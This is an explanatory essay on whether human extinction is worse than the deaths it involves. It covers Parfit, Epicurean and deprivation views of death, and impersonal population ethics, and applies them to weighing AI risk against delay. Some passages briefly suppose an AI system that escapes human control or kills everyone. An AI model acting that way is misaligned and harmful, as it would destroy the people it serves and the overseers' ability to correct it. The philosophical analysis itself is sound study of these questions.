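# Does human extinction add harm beyond the deaths of people now alive? Epicurean, deprivation and impersonal views, and what they imply for AI risk and delay

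## The question: does extinction add anything to the deaths?

Human extinction means that no humans are left and none will be born. Nearly everyone agrees that a catastrophe that killed all living people would be terrible, but they agree much less about why. Some philosophers think it would be bad only because of the deaths and the suffering. Others think the absence of everyone who might have been born later would be a further loss, perhaps a far larger one, and a few think that absence would be an improvement. The dispute now matters in practice because some researchers believe advanced artificial intelligence could kill everyone, while others (sometimes the same people) expect it to cure diseases that now kill tens of millions a year.

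The philosopher Derek Parfit posed the best-known version of the question in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. Each outcome is worse than the one before, and he asked which of the two differences is greater. He supposed that most people would choose the difference between peace and the 99% war, but he thought the difference between the 99% war and the 100% war was "very much greater".

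This answer is surprising given the number of deaths at each step. About 8.3 billion people were alive in July 2026, according to *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a note from the Japanese agricultural research centre JIRCAS; the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) has 8.2 billion. On the higher figure, Parfit's 99% war kills about 8.217 billion people, and killing the survivors too adds 83 million deaths. If every death counts the same, the first step is 99 times the size of the second, so anyone who finds the second step larger must be counting something besides deaths.

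Suppose each death counts as one unit of harm, and let L be whatever extinction adds beyond the deaths. The second step is larger only if 83 million + L is more than 8,217 million, so L must exceed 8,134 million, equivalent to the deaths of 98% of everyone alive. For the second step to be very much greater, L has to be many times that. Choosing the first step therefore doesn't show that someone gives the future no weight, because they could think its loss is as bad as a billion deaths and still find the first step larger.

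Parfit thought L was huge because civilization could last far longer than it has so far. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If we take its age as 5,000 years and picture the whole possible history as a single day, what has happened so far would take up a little under half a second. A war that spares 83 million people may leave the rest of that history intact, provided the survivors recover. If they never rebuild, or die out within a few generations, most of the difference in harm between the two wars disappears. Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret the happiness that never comes about. Others care little for sums of happiness and would regret the lost achievements in science, the arts and moral progress, the best of which they expect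 to lie ahead.

Another reason the deaths alone do not set extinction apart is that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too early, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. Almost all of today's 8.3 billion people will be dead in a little over a century whatever happens. Extinction would shorten their lives and mean that nobody outlives them. Mogensen asks, "What's the importance of that?", and the answers differ widely.

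### Going extinct and being extinct

Two terms from the philosopher Émile Torres's *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (2025) help distinguish the answers to this question. *Going extinct* is the process by which the last humans die, including any pain and early death it involves. *Being extinct* is the state afterwards, in which no humans exist. The distinction is like the one between dying and being dead. One person may dread only the pain of dying, while another may also dread no longer existing.

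Torres imagines asking two people whether it would be bad if a pandemic wiped out humanity. Both say yes. The first means only that the pandemic would cause horrific suffering and cut some eight billion lives short. She thinks people who never exist cannot suffer, so their absence harms nobody. She holds an *equivalence view*, on which extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths involved in going extinct. The second holds a *further-loss view*, which accepts that the suffering and deaths are bad but adds that being extinct is bad too. Someone with this view may think being extinct is by far the worst part.

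*Pro-extinction views* are a third family. People who hold them think extinction would be better than survival. Torres mentions two familiar grounds for this, the pessimist's belief that life is not worth living and the radical environmentalist's belief that humans are destroying the biosphere. Most pro-extinctionists would like people to stop having children and do not favour killing anyone.

Nearly everyone in all three families condemns the killing in a violent catastrophe, so their disagreement is easier to see in a case without killing. In one such case, everyone freely decides to have no children, and the last generation lives long, comfortable lives. This is unrealistic, because the last old people would need someone to look after them. On an equivalence view, nothing bad has happened. A pro-extinctionist would welcome the outcome, but on a further-loss view it may be very bad, even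 though no one suffered or died early.

The same three-way split can be shown on a graph, with the share of the population that a catastrophe kills on the horizontal axis and how bad the catastrophe is on the vertical axis. The line can be the same for all three families of views at first, rising steadily as more people die, but it diverges at 100%. For the equivalence theorist, the badness "plateaus", in Torres's word, once the last person has died, and for someone who agrees with Parfit, it "skyrockets". For the pro-extinctionist, it drops, though not necessarily to zero, because the killing was still terrible.

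If the line climbs ten centimetres between no deaths and 8.3 billion, the last 1% of deaths accounts for one millimetre of it. A further-loss theorist can add a jump of any height at extinction. A jump of two or three centimetres is a coherent view, and it leaves Parfit's first step the larger one. Torres cites the astronomer Carl Sagan's estimate that 500 trillion people could live on Earth over the next ten million years. If each of those missing lives counts as one death, the line jumps about six kilometres.

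The word "human" is also ambiguous. Some writers use it for any descendants or successors we might have, including digital ones, so by their definition *Homo sapiens* could vanish without human extinction. Torres warns that two people who both say they oppose extinction may therefore want opposite things. Here, extinction means the end of our own species, whatever comes after it.

### Worse for someone, or just worse

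Much of the disagreement between equivalence and further-loss views comes from a more general one about what makes one outcome worse than another. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Parfit's description of the idea that "what is bad must be bad for someone". For example, a loose stair makes things worse because somebody trips on it and breaks a wrist, which is bad for that person.

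On an *impersonal view*, one outcome can be worse than another even if it is worse for no one. Suppose a woman has an infection that would give any child she conceives this month a painful lifelong condition, but that will clear up by spring. If she waits, she will have a healthy child, but a different one, from a different egg and sperm. The child she conceives now would have a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so it is hard to say that conceiving now is worse for that child. Many people still think it would be better to wait, which is an impersonal judgment.

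In an earlier essay on the philosopher Jan Narveson, Parfit set a sample principle of each kind side by side. The impersonal one ran "We ought to increase happiness" and the person-affecting one "It is better to do what affects people for the better." Most of the argument about extinction fits in the space between those two sentences. Once the last person has died, no one exists for whom things could be going badly, and the people who might have been born are not anybody. Someone who accepts the person-affecting principle will therefore tend to end up with an equivalence view. (Writers on the timing of AI often use "person-affecting" more narrowly, for a view that counts only people now alive.)

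On an impersonal view, extinction can involve a loss beyond the deaths themselves, but it does not necessarily do so. The best-known impersonal view is the *total view*, on which one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The absence of future lives is then an enormous loss if those lives would be good, but a benefit if they would be miserable on balance.

### Whether death is a harm is a separate matter

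Both of Torres's imaginary people have so far assumed that the pandemic harms its victims by killing them. But according to the *Epicurean view*, named after the Greek philosopher Epicurus, death does not harm the person who dies, because no one is left to be harmed. The opposing view, the *deprivation account*, is that death does a person harm equal to the good life it takes from them.

This looks like the same dispute over again, since "no one is there to be harmed" turns up in both. But whether death harms the one who dies is a question about people who have existed, and whether missing future people are a loss is a question about people who never will. A person can answer either one without being committed on the other, which gives four positions on what is bad about extinction:

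| | Missing future people are no loss | Missing future people are a loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Death harms the one who dies** (deprivation account) | The suffering, and the years of life taken from 8.3 billion people | The suffering, the years taken from the living, and all the good lives that never begin |
| **Death does not harm the one who dies** (Epicurean view) | Only the pain and fear of going extinct | The pain and fear, and the good life that is missing from the world afterwards |

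Suppose everyone dies tonight, painlessly and without warning. A deprivation theorist and an Epicurean who both give no weight to future people hold equivalence views, but they disagree about this case. The deprivation theorist counts 8.3 billion victims, while the Epicurean can find nothing bad in it. They agree about a case where everyone freely stops having children, because nobody dies early and neither considers the missing generations a loss.

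Jeff McMahan, in *Death and the Value of Life* (1988), shows how the position in the bottom right-hand cell could be coherent. It may seem inconsistent to say that a woman of thirty is not harmed by losing the rest of her life, but that it is a loss if somebody else's life never starts. Even if the Epicurean is right that death is not bad for the person who dies, it can still be good for a person to go on living, since she is there to enjoy it. Her death prevents something that would have been good for someone, so it is bad, though not for her. McMahan calls this kind of badness "quasi-impersonal", and he says that it is bad in the same way when a person who would have had a good life never comes into existence.

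Most people assume that if living on is good for someone, then dying must be worse for them. McMahan's position requires him to deny this when one of the alternatives is not existing. He offers the position only as a fallback, because he thinks the Epicurean argument fails anyway. Still, it shows that an Epicurean can regret extinction very much. Such a person would regard both an early death and a birth that never happens as a loss of good life from the world, and would have no special reason to put the 8.3 billion people now alive ahead of the generations after them.

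The table leaves out some positions. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of future people is a gain. Someone else may see no loss in the missing people as such but hold that humanity, or its art and science, has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake. That person holds a further-loss view from the left-hand column.

### Why the answer matters for AI

Three concerns about advanced AI compete for attention and money. *Misalignment* is an AI system's failure to pursue what its makers or users intend, which at worst ends in loss of human control. *Misuse* is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, for instance to design a pathogen. *Delay* is the arrival of advanced AI later than was possible, whether by choice for the sake of safety or for another reason. About 170,000 people die every day, and during a delay some of them die of causes that the AI might have cured. Work on misalignment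 and misuse can take time, so reducing those risks can conflict with preventing these deaths.

How to trade them off depends partly on how bad extinction is. *How important is population ethics* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, gives an example that shows when the philosophy makes a difference. We can either save 100 million people from malaria, with virtual certainty, or remove a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. The post assumes that all lives are equally good and that a 1% chance of saving a hundred people is worth as much as saving one for sure. At today's population, a 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 830 million expected deaths, well over 100 million, so someone who cares only about people now alive should remove the risk of war. Someone who cares about future generations should do the same, and has more reasons to.

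Now lower the chance of war. For the person who counts only the living, the balance tips at 100 million divided by 8.3 billion, or about 1.2%, and below that malaria comes first. If being extinct is ten times as bad again as the 8.3 billion deaths, the balance tips only at about 0.11%. Between those two figures the two people give opposite advice, though they agree on every fact. (An Epicurean of the bottom left-hand cell cannot use this sum at all, and would have to compare the pain and grief on each side.)

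The same kind of calculation bears on how long it is worth waiting to make AI safer, with deaths during the delay replacing the malaria deaths and an AI catastrophe replacing the war. It also bears on which catastrophe to work on. Suppose that misuse of AI threatened to kill 99% of people and misalignment threatened to kill everyone, with equal probability. On an equivalence view that counts deaths, the two would be almost equally urgent, because misalignment would kill just 83 million more people out of 8.3 billion. Parfit would have put nearly all the effort into misalignment.

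## The Epicurean view: death does not harm the one who dies

The Greek philosopher Epicurus (about 341–270 BCE) held that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself. He also thought that people make themselves miserable by fearing death, and his case against that fear takes up only a few lines of a short guide to living well, the *Letter to Menoeceus*. In steps, it runs:

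1. Nothing is good or bad for a person without awareness.
2. Death is the end of all awareness.
3. So death is neither good nor bad for the person who has died.

He adds that we never exist at the same time as our death, because we stop existing when it comes. He concludes that dreading death is foolish, because if something causes no trouble when it is present, the pain of anticipating it is groundless. Step 3 also implies that death cannot benefit the one who dies, which is a problem for anyone who thinks it can be a mercy to a patient in agony.

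The Roman poet Lucretius put this philosophy into Latin verse and added a comparison with the time before birth. In *De Rerum Natura* (1916 translation) he recalls that the wars between Carthage and Rome for mastery of the world terrified everyone alive but did nothing to people not yet born. He describes that earlier time as a mirror of the time after our deaths, and argues that if the time before birth was no misfortune for us, the time after death won't be either. He applies this even to the ruin of the world, writing that once we are gone nothing can touch us, "not if earth confounded were with sea, and sea with heaven".

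Lucretius suggests why people still mind death. He describes a man who grieves that wild beasts will tear his corpse, because he secretly pictures himself standing beside the body and forgets that no second self will be there to suffer. People can easily make the same mistake about extinction when they imagine the empty cities and feel lonely on behalf of a spectator who isn't there. But this can't be the whole explanation because, as the London Review of Books' *After the Meteor Strike* points out, not everyone who fears death expects to experience being dead.

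### Rosenbaum's reconstruction

The standard modern defence comes from the philosopher Stephen Rosenbaum. Rosenbaum (1986), in *How to Be Dead and Not Care*, begins by separating three things that the word "death" can mean. *Dying* is a process that happens to a living person and may hurt a great deal. *Death* is the moment at which it ends, and may take no time at all. *Being dead* is the state that follows. His argument concerns only being dead:

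1. A state of affairs can be bad for someone only if that person is able to experience it at some time.
2. People can experience only what begins before their deaths.
3. Nobody's being dead begins before their death.
4. So being dead is not bad for the person who is dead.

Premise 3 is true by definition. For premise 2, Rosenbaum argues that you can experience something only if it affects you. Effects come after their causes, and someone who no longer exists can't be affected by anything. (A corpse can, but he doesn't think the person is the corpse.) He supports premise 1 with the case of a man who is permanently deaf. If an orchestra plays Mozart atrociously in front of him, the performance isn't bad for him, and Rosenbaum thinks this is because the man can't experience it.

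The example is weaker than it looks, because deafness spares the man something unpleasant. If the orchestra played superbly instead, many people would say that he is worse off than he would be if he could hear. The usual complaint against death is similarly that the dead miss good things. An Epicurean can answer that the deaf man at least exists, but that answer relies on his existence rather than his capacity for experience, so premise 1 would have to change.

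### Extinction without victims

On the Epicurean view, if everyone died tonight, instantly and without warning, nobody would be harmed. When one person dies, the grief still harms family and friends, but here nobody would be left to grieve. The view therefore implies that the painless end of humanity would harm fewer people than a single road accident that leaves a widow.

Oddly, this means that an Epicurean who counts only harms to people must find more harm in Parfit's 99% war than in his 100% war, if both are painless. The 99% war would leave 83 million people in the ruins, nearly all of them bereaved, while the 100% war would leave no one. But the Epicurean can't say that the 100% war would have been better for those survivors, since he thinks death neither harms nor benefits the person who dies.

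A slow plague would harm people on this view, because their pain and fear would count in full. Rosenbaum compares the dread of being dead with the dread of a root canal. The dental patient suffers both the dread and the pain, whereas the person who dreads being dead suffers only the dread. That dread is still bad, even if it is baseless. If astronomers announced that a comet would kill everyone painlessly in a year, people might go through as much as 8.3 billion person-years of fear, and on this view all the harm would fall within that year. The harm would be just as great if the comet missed, and the astronomers could prevent the fear by keeping quiet.

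### Must we be able to experience a harm?

Few people will accept that a false alarm could be as bad as the real thing, and the premise about experience is the obvious one to question. The philosopher Thomas Nagel challenged it with the case of a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but who never finds out. Surely this is a misfortune for him. Rosenbaum replies that his premise requires only that the man *could* experience the betrayal, and he could. This reply saves the premise but makes it harder to see why anyone should believe it, because if a betrayal can be bad for a man who never feels its effects, it seems strange to insist that he must be able to feel them.

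In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, the philosopher Simon Cushing takes the stricter view that only suffering harms us, so the deceived man is not harmed. Cushing suspects that we secretly imagine the man finding out. If he did find out and really didn't care, we would say he had not been harmed. His friends have *wronged* him, which is different from harming him.

Nagel also describes a brain injury that leaves an intelligent adult with the mind of a contented infant. She doesn't suffer, and there is nothing for her to find out, but most people think something terrible has happened to her. Cushing suggests that she may not be the same person after the injury, or that our reaction may rest on prejudice against people with mental disabilities. The first suggestion doesn't help him much, because if the injury ended one person's existence and began another's, it was a kind of death, and it still looks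 like a disaster for the person who is gone.

Another objection accepts that all good and bad lie in experience but denies that Epicurus's conclusion follows. According to Voorhoeve (2018), in *Epicurus on Pleasure, a Complete Life, and Death*, the premises show that being dead isn't bad *in itself*, but it may still be bad by comparison if the person would otherwise have had more pleasure. The economist and philosopher John Broome (2008) goes further in *What is your life worth?*, arguing that Epicurus's hedonism implies that death normally does harm you, even though there is no time at which it does so. The deprivation account starts from this comparison with the life the person would otherwise have had.

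Voorhoeve accepts the comparison and instead defends Epicurus through his idea of a good life. A sage who is free from pain and worry already has a complete life, and more years in that state wouldn't make it better, so death deprives him of nothing. People in the ancient world had good reason to want this outlook, because a strong desire for a long life meant constant anxiety. Voorhoeve cites estimates that fewer than half of them lived to 20, and that a 20-year-old had an 8% chance of dying within five years. But his defence covers only sages, who must be few among today's 8.3 billion people, so an early death would still harm almost everyone.

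Lucretius's comparison between the time before birth and the time after death is also less exact than it seems. Nagel argued that a person who dies at forty could have lived longer, but could not have been born much earlier, because anyone born much earlier would have been someone else. Rosenbaum replies that if the time of our birth is essential to who we are, the time of our death should be too. This is hard to believe. A woman who recovers from an illness that might have killed her is still the same woman, whereas a child conceived ten years earlier would have come from a different egg and sperm. But Nagel's argument doesn't cover every case. An embryo frozen for ten years could have become the same child ten years sooner, yet few people born from frozen embryos regret the delay.

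### Reasons to stay alive and not to kill

If death isn't bad for us, why avoid it? In a passage reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Dark Side* (2016), the philosopher John Martin Fischer imagines an Epicurean on a railway track in front of a fast train that will kill him instantly, and asks "why exactly should one step aside". Epicurus's remarks don't give much of an answer. He writes that the wise person neither rejects life nor fears its end, and wants the most pleasant time rather than the longest, just as he chooses the most pleasant food and not simply the larger portion. The man on the track might step aside for the sake of his children. But if an asteroid were about to kill everyone, he would no longer have that reason to save himself, because his children would die too.

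The philosopher David Hershenov offers a better one. Being dead isn't bad for the man, but more life would be good for him, so he has reason to seek it. Hershenov uses the same idea to explain why murder is wrong. Explaining this is the most serious problem for Epicureans, because a painless murder seems to have no victim. Cushing admits that his own view appears to make attempted murder worse for the victim than successful murder. On Hershenov's account, murder is wrong because it prevents the victim from enjoying more good life, even though it does not harm her.

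Wataru Sasaki's *Epicureanism, Death, and the Wrongness of Killing* (2025) reviews this and other attempts. The philosopher Travis Timmerman objects to Hershenov's that killing prevents good life in exactly the cases that count as harm on the deprivation account, so the two sides may differ only over whether to use the word "harm". Sasaki thinks an Epicurean can resist this objection, because a real comparison needs two states with some value for the person, and the dead aren't in any state. But it is then ad hoc to explain the wrongness of killing by prevented goods when ordinary harm explains why every other injury is wrong.

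Other Epicureans explain the wrongness of killing by something other than the victim's welfare. One explanation is that murder hurts families and societies. Sasaki replies that if this were the only reason, genocide would be bad only for the people left behind, and killing a friendless person would hardly be wrong. Extinction leaves nobody behind to be hurt in this way. The philosopher Mikel Burley maintains that the wrongness of killing is so certain that it needs no justification. This doesn't explain why killing a mite or killing in self-defence is different, and the natural explanation appeals to harm. In an earlier paper, *Is death a bad thing?* (2008), Burley tentatively accepts the Epicurean claim but, for moral reasons, only about one's own death. The argument doesn't seem to allow that restriction, since its premises are the same whoever dies.

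Cushing relies on the difference between wrongs and harms. A murderer violates the victim's right to determine her own life, and does so in the act of killing, while she is still alive. This applies to extinction too, but only if there is a wrongdoer. Someone who released a painless and instantly lethal pathogen would wrong 8.3 billion people, and so might the makers of an AI system who recklessly let it kill everyone. But if a natural disaster killed everyone just as painlessly, nobody would have violated anyone's rights, and Cushing's answer would give us nothing to regret on the victims' behalf.

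Tim Burkhardt, whose dissertation *Death is Nothing!* (2020) defends Epicureanism, has an answer that doesn't need a wrongdoer, which Sasaki discusses at length. If Paulo is blindfolded at his birthday party and about to swing a bat at a piñata, and his friend Dolores may be standing within reach, he has a reason not to swing, even if she is in fact at the far end of the garden. Similarly, Epicureans have a reason not to kill because they can't be certain that death is harmless. If the strength of that reason scales with the probability that death is a harm, an Epicurean who puts that probability at one in ten should treat the painless extinction of 8.3 billion people as if it had 830 million victims, whatever causes it.

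Sasaki objects that Burkhardt's argument gives *Epicureans* a reason not to kill but doesn't show that Epicureanism can explain why killing is wrong. Pascal's wager likewise may give us a reason to believe in God, but it doesn't show that God exists. Sasaki concludes that none of the answers succeeds and that this is enough reason to reject the view. Sasaki may be right about the theory, but someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction needs a reason to act, and Burkhardt supplies one.

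### A worse world with nobody worse off

Even if Epicurus is right about death, extinction could still be bad in other ways. Rosenbaum says his conclusion leaves open whether a person's being dead is bad for others, or bad without being bad for anyone. An argument about whether the dead can suffer harm also doesn't address the loss of future generations. Schell (1982), in *The fate of the Earth*, isolates that loss with the case of universal sterility, which would end the species even though "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day".

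An Epicurean can therefore accept the total view, as McMahan's fallback position already suggests. Suppose that, without extinction tonight, people now alive would live an average of forty more good years each. Extinction would then prevent 332 billion years of good life, which the total view counts as making the outcome worse whether or not anyone suffers the loss. It counts the lives of later generations in the same way. So an Epicurean and a deprivation theorist who both hold the total view, and who agree on how good each life would be, will rank all outcomes the same way. Their dispute about death makes no practical difference unless one of them also counts harms to particular people.

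The Epicurean view of death fits somewhat awkwardly with the total view. Someone who agrees with Epicurus because they think nothing is bad unless it is bad *for* somebody will probably want to say the same about an empty world. But Epicurus's premise was that good and bad require awareness, and the total view is consistent with that, because it counts the welfare in lives that people would have experienced. To reject the total view he would need the person-affecting view as a further premise, and the *Letter to Menoeceus* contains no argument for it. Lucretius has Nature tell an old man to stop complaining and make room for later generations, who need the matter he is made of, but that doesn't console the last generation.

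## The deprivation view: death takes away the life one would have had

The deprivation account accepts Epicurus's point that being dead is not unpleasant. Nagel argued in *Death* (1970), where most of the modern discussion starts, that if death is bad, it can only be because of what it takes away. Life is a good that people can have more or less of, and Bach had more of it than Schubert because he lived longer. But death doesn't get worse the longer someone has been dead. Shakespeare has been dead three hundred years longer than Proust, and nobody thinks his misfortune is greater. Similarly, most people wouldn't much mind being frozen for three centuries if they could then wake up and live out the rest of their lives, except that their friends would be gone.

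A subtraction expresses the idea exactly:

*harm of a death = welfare of the life the person would otherwise have had − welfare of the life the person did have*

Both terms cover a whole life, so events before the death normally appear in both and cancel out. Broome writes in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life* that what you lose by dying is "not your life, but only the rest of ...".

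Suppose a year in good health counts as one unit. If a woman dies at 20 and would otherwise have lived in good health to 80, her death deprives her of 60 units. If a man dies at 85 and would otherwise have lived six more years, in such poor health that each was worth half a unit, his death deprives him of 3. Her death is therefore twenty times as bad for her as his is for him, which fits the common view that it is sadder to die young.

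On this view, death can also be good for the person who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. If she would otherwise have had 25 good years and then five bad ones, she has lost a lot. If she would have had 25 bad years and then five fairly good ones, dying was good for her. Nagel would have called fewer deaths good than most people would, because he thought experience so valuable in itself that life can be worth living even when its pains outweigh its pleasures. The Encyclopedia argues that this is implausible to anyone who would rather be unconscious during surgery than feel it.

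### When does the harm happen?

Epicurus argued that there is no time at which death could harm us. Pointing to the moment of death doesn't answer him, because people can suffer a harm later than its cause. In Broome's example, someone drops a banana skin on the road, and you are harmed only later, when you slip on it.

The philosopher George Pitcher suggested that the harm occurs before death, because a death can thwart desires its victim has while still alive. If a woman will die before finishing the novel she is writing, things are already going badly for her in that respect, although she doesn't know it. This works only if a thwarted desire is bad for us whether or not we notice. It also leaves out much of what people regret about an early death, which is the loss of good years, including pleasures and projects the person had not yet thought of wanting.

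The philosopher Ben Bradley puts the harm after death, in the years when the victim would have been enjoying life. He thinks she can be worse off in those years than she would have been only if she has some level of welfare while dead, and he sets it at zero. Luper (2009), reviewing Bradley's *Well-being and Death*, objects that having no level of welfare is different from having a level of zero, just as the number 5 has no temperature rather than a temperature of zero. Bradley also argues that if an anvil is about to hit Kris, it is reasonable for Kris not to care whether it kills him at once or leaves him in a coma for ten years until he dies. Bradley infers that Kris would have the same welfare, zero, in both cases. But Luper points out that the good and bad things that happen to Kris in those ten years can add up to zero without his having a level of welfare, just as the sum for a shoe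 is zero.

The philosopher Fred Feldman does not assign the harm of death to a particular time. On his view, the claim that someone's death is bad for them compares two whole lives, and if it is true, it is timelessly true, in the way that 6 is less than 7. Broome reaches a similar conclusion and illustrates it by comparing a life to a book. If a publisher cuts the last chapter, the book loses 6,000 words, but none of the remaining pages loses any. Every missing word would have been on some page, and every missing pleasure would have come at some time, but the loss appears only when we compare the wholes. This seems to be the best answer. It means giving up the assumption that every harm has a date, but there is little reason to accept that assumption except that most harms do have one.

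Bradley and Feldman disagree about when death harms the person who dies, but they agree on the size of the harm. If everyone died tonight, Bradley would place the harm in the decades afterwards. It would shrink to zero early in the next century, when the last of today's babies would otherwise have died. Feldman wouldn't assign the harm to any particular time.

### The time before birth

Lucretius's comparison with the time before birth is harder to deal with, because a late birth seems to shorten a life just as an early death does. Nagel replied that nobody could have been born much earlier than they were, but he wasn't fully satisfied with this answer. In a footnote, he credits Robert Nozick with a story about people who grow from spores. The spores have existed for ages, but they never hatch naturally more than a hundred years before they must die. Then someone finds a way to hatch them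 early, which gives people thousands of years of active life. Anyone who hatched at the usual time has missed those years. Nagel thought they might regret this, but not in the way people mind the prospect of death, so he suspected that the deprivation account leaves something out.

It may leave out our attitude to time. Parfit observed that we want good things to be in our future and bad things in our past. Someone who has lost track of the date would rather find that their holiday starts tomorrow than that it ended yesterday. As Feldman (2011) recounts in *Brueckner and Fischer On the Evil of Death*, Anthony Brueckner and John Martin Fischer used a version of this bias to explain why early death troubles us and late birth does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that we have plans, which we can carry out only in the future.

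Neither explanation shows that the extra years from an earlier birth would be worthless. Most people who had to die tomorrow would rather have lived a thousand good years than fifty. A deprivation theorist may therefore have to accept, as some do, that late birth is the same kind of loss as death, even though we don't feel it. This doesn't affect any decision about extinction, because nobody can give the people now alive an earlier birth.

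### Is a newborn's death the worst?

The formula also implies that a baby who would have lived to 80 in good health loses more by dying than the woman of 20 does, 80 units compared with 60. Bradley accepts that it is usually worse to die in infancy than later, but many people don't. The implication is even harder to accept for a fetus. McMahan, in *Early Death and Later Suffering*, thinks we begin to exist when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, probably not long before 28 weeks. If so, the formula implies that the death of a 28-week-old fetus is a greater misfortune than a teenager's.

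The Global Burden of Disease study, which influences decisions about health spending, measures deaths by the life they take away and begins counting at birth. McMahan says this implies that we should save a certain number of very premature infants rather than a larger number of ten-year-olds, which he thinks would be a terrible mistake.

His alternative, the *time-relative interest account*, starts from an argument of Parfit's. Suppose a surgeon transplants the two halves of a dying man's brain into two other bodies, and both patients wake up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, so strictly speaking he no longer exists. But he has kept most of what he could want from survival. Parfit concluded that our reason to care about our own future comes from the ties that normally accompany identity, such as memories, beliefs, intentions and traits of character, rather than from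 identity itself. Unlike identity, which is all or nothing, these ties can be strong or weak.

In a more recent essay, *Utilitarianism and Interests*, McMahan makes the strength of a person's interest in a future benefit depend on the size of the benefit and on how strongly the person is tied to the self who would enjoy it. A simple way to combine the two is to multiply them for each lost year and add up the results:

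*misfortune of a death = sum, over the lost years, of (welfare in that year × strength of the person's ties to it)*

McMahan gives no numbers, but if the strength of the ties averages 0.05 for the baby and 0.8 for the woman of 20, the baby's loss of 80 units counts as 4 and the woman's loss of 60 counts as 48. The baby would have grown into the person who enjoyed those years, but would have shared almost nothing with that person. For McMahan, dying just after one begins to exist is much like never existing, so the difference between losing a life and never getting one is a matter of degree.

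Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, defends the common intuition about infants in another way and objects to McMahan's account. One of his objections concerns a life in three stages with welfare of 1, −1 and 4. Its total is 4, so it is better than a life of 1, 1 and 1, which is better than a life that ends after the first stage with a total of 1. Suppose that in the first stage the person has full ties to the second stage but ties of only 0.2 to the third. On McMahan's account, the rest of her life then counts as −1 + 0.8, or −0.2, so it seems better for her to die after the first stage. This makes the ranking circular, with 4 better than 3, 3 better than 1, and 1 better than 4.

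McMahan answers that the first two comparisons are between whole lives, while the last is about what the person has reason to care about at one moment. This removes the contradiction but limits how we can use his account. He says it measures the strength of the interests that a death frustrates, not how much worse the death makes the outcome. Someone adding up the harm of a catastrophe may want to know how much worse the outcome is.

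Broome also says that, looking back, dying as an infant would have been a great loss to him because he would have missed all the good life he has had since. McMahan replies that an adult's interest in having survived infancy can never be frustrated, because if the infant had died, there would have been no adult to have that interest. He adds that if such interests had moral weight, they would also count against contraception.

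### Adding up the losses in extinction

On the deprivation account, extinction tonight would harm the 8.3 billion people now alive by depriving them of 332 billion years of life in total, assuming they have 40 years left on average. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) gets the 40-year average by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding. This average is probably a bit low, because someone who has already reached 30 can expect to live past 73.

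Since all these people will die sooner or later anyway, the harm lies in how far extinction brings their deaths forward.

Parfit's 99% war would take about 329 billion life-years, and killing the remaining 83 million people would take another 3.3 billion. Even if those 83 million were all children with 70 years ahead of them, they would lose only 5.8 billion. The total loss rises steadily with the number of deaths and doesn't jump when the last person dies, so the deprivation account taken alone is an equivalence view. McMahan's version discounts what the youngest lose, which makes the total smaller but doesn't produce a jump either.

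The formula measures only harm to the person who dies, so children who are never born add nothing to the total. Nagel thought that Beethoven's childlessness may have been sad for him, or for the world, but was not a misfortune for the children he never had, because a loss needs someone to suffer it. The formula still leaves room for other kinds of loss. Broome compares worlds in the same way he compares lives, and a world without a particular child may be worse than a world with her, even if it is worse for nobody.

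### How much depends on the alternative

The harm of a death depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone next week, an AI system that killed everyone tonight would take only a week from each person, and the total loss would be about 160 million life-years instead of 332 billion.

The lives people would otherwise have had could also be much better than life is now. If medicine were about to give everyone alive another 400 healthy years, extinction tonight would deprive them of 3.3 trillion life-years, ten times as many as before. Bostrom uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years for a world in which superintelligent AI has cured ageing.

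Ordinary deaths would become far worse too. The man who died at 85 lost 3 units when his alternative was six years of poor health. If a heart attack killed him the day before he could have had the new treatment, he would lose 400 units, about as much as the woman of 20. The 170,000 people who died that day would lose 68 million life-years between them, as many as if 1.7 million people had each lost 40 years.

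Most people who die before the treatment arrives will miss it by more than a day, and some would have died of something else in the meantime. If the man had a one-in-ten chance of living to receive it, his expected loss from missing it would be 40 years, still more than ten times his original loss.

Counting years that medicine might have supplied as years that death took away may seem odd, since we don't usually say that people who died in 1800 lost centuries of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example: most of us would be better off as geniuses, but not being one hardly seems to harm us. The philosopher Kai Draper suggests that missing something good doesn't harm us if it was very unlikely anyway. Nagel also thought there must be some limit on which unrealized possibilities count as misfortunes, and noted that blindness is no misfortune for a mole. But he doubted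 that death becomes harmless just because it is normal. If we were all bound to die after six months of agony, the agony would be no less unpleasant for being universal. He also wrote that "death at 80 would be a tragedy" if people normally lived for a thousand years.

When there is a decision to make, Broome avoids this problem by listing the possible results of each option, judging how good people's lives would be in each, and weighting each result by its probability. We can do this without settling what life a person would have had. A one-in-ten chance of another 400 years then counts as 40 years, whether or not we call it a harm to miss them.

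These figures assume that the four-hundredth extra year is as good as the first. The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that life could stay good indefinitely. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play who has lived for 342 years and grown tired of life. Williams thought that we keep going because of our *categorical desires*, which give us a reason to stay alive. A father who wants to give his daughter a good start in life has such a desire. Even a woman who wants to die may want to be well fed for as long as she lives, but that gives her no reason to go on. Williams argued that we will eventually run out of categorical desires and become unbearably bored unless our characters change. But if they change enough to prevent this, the distant future will have little to do with what we now want to live for, and it may be unclear whether the person living then is us.

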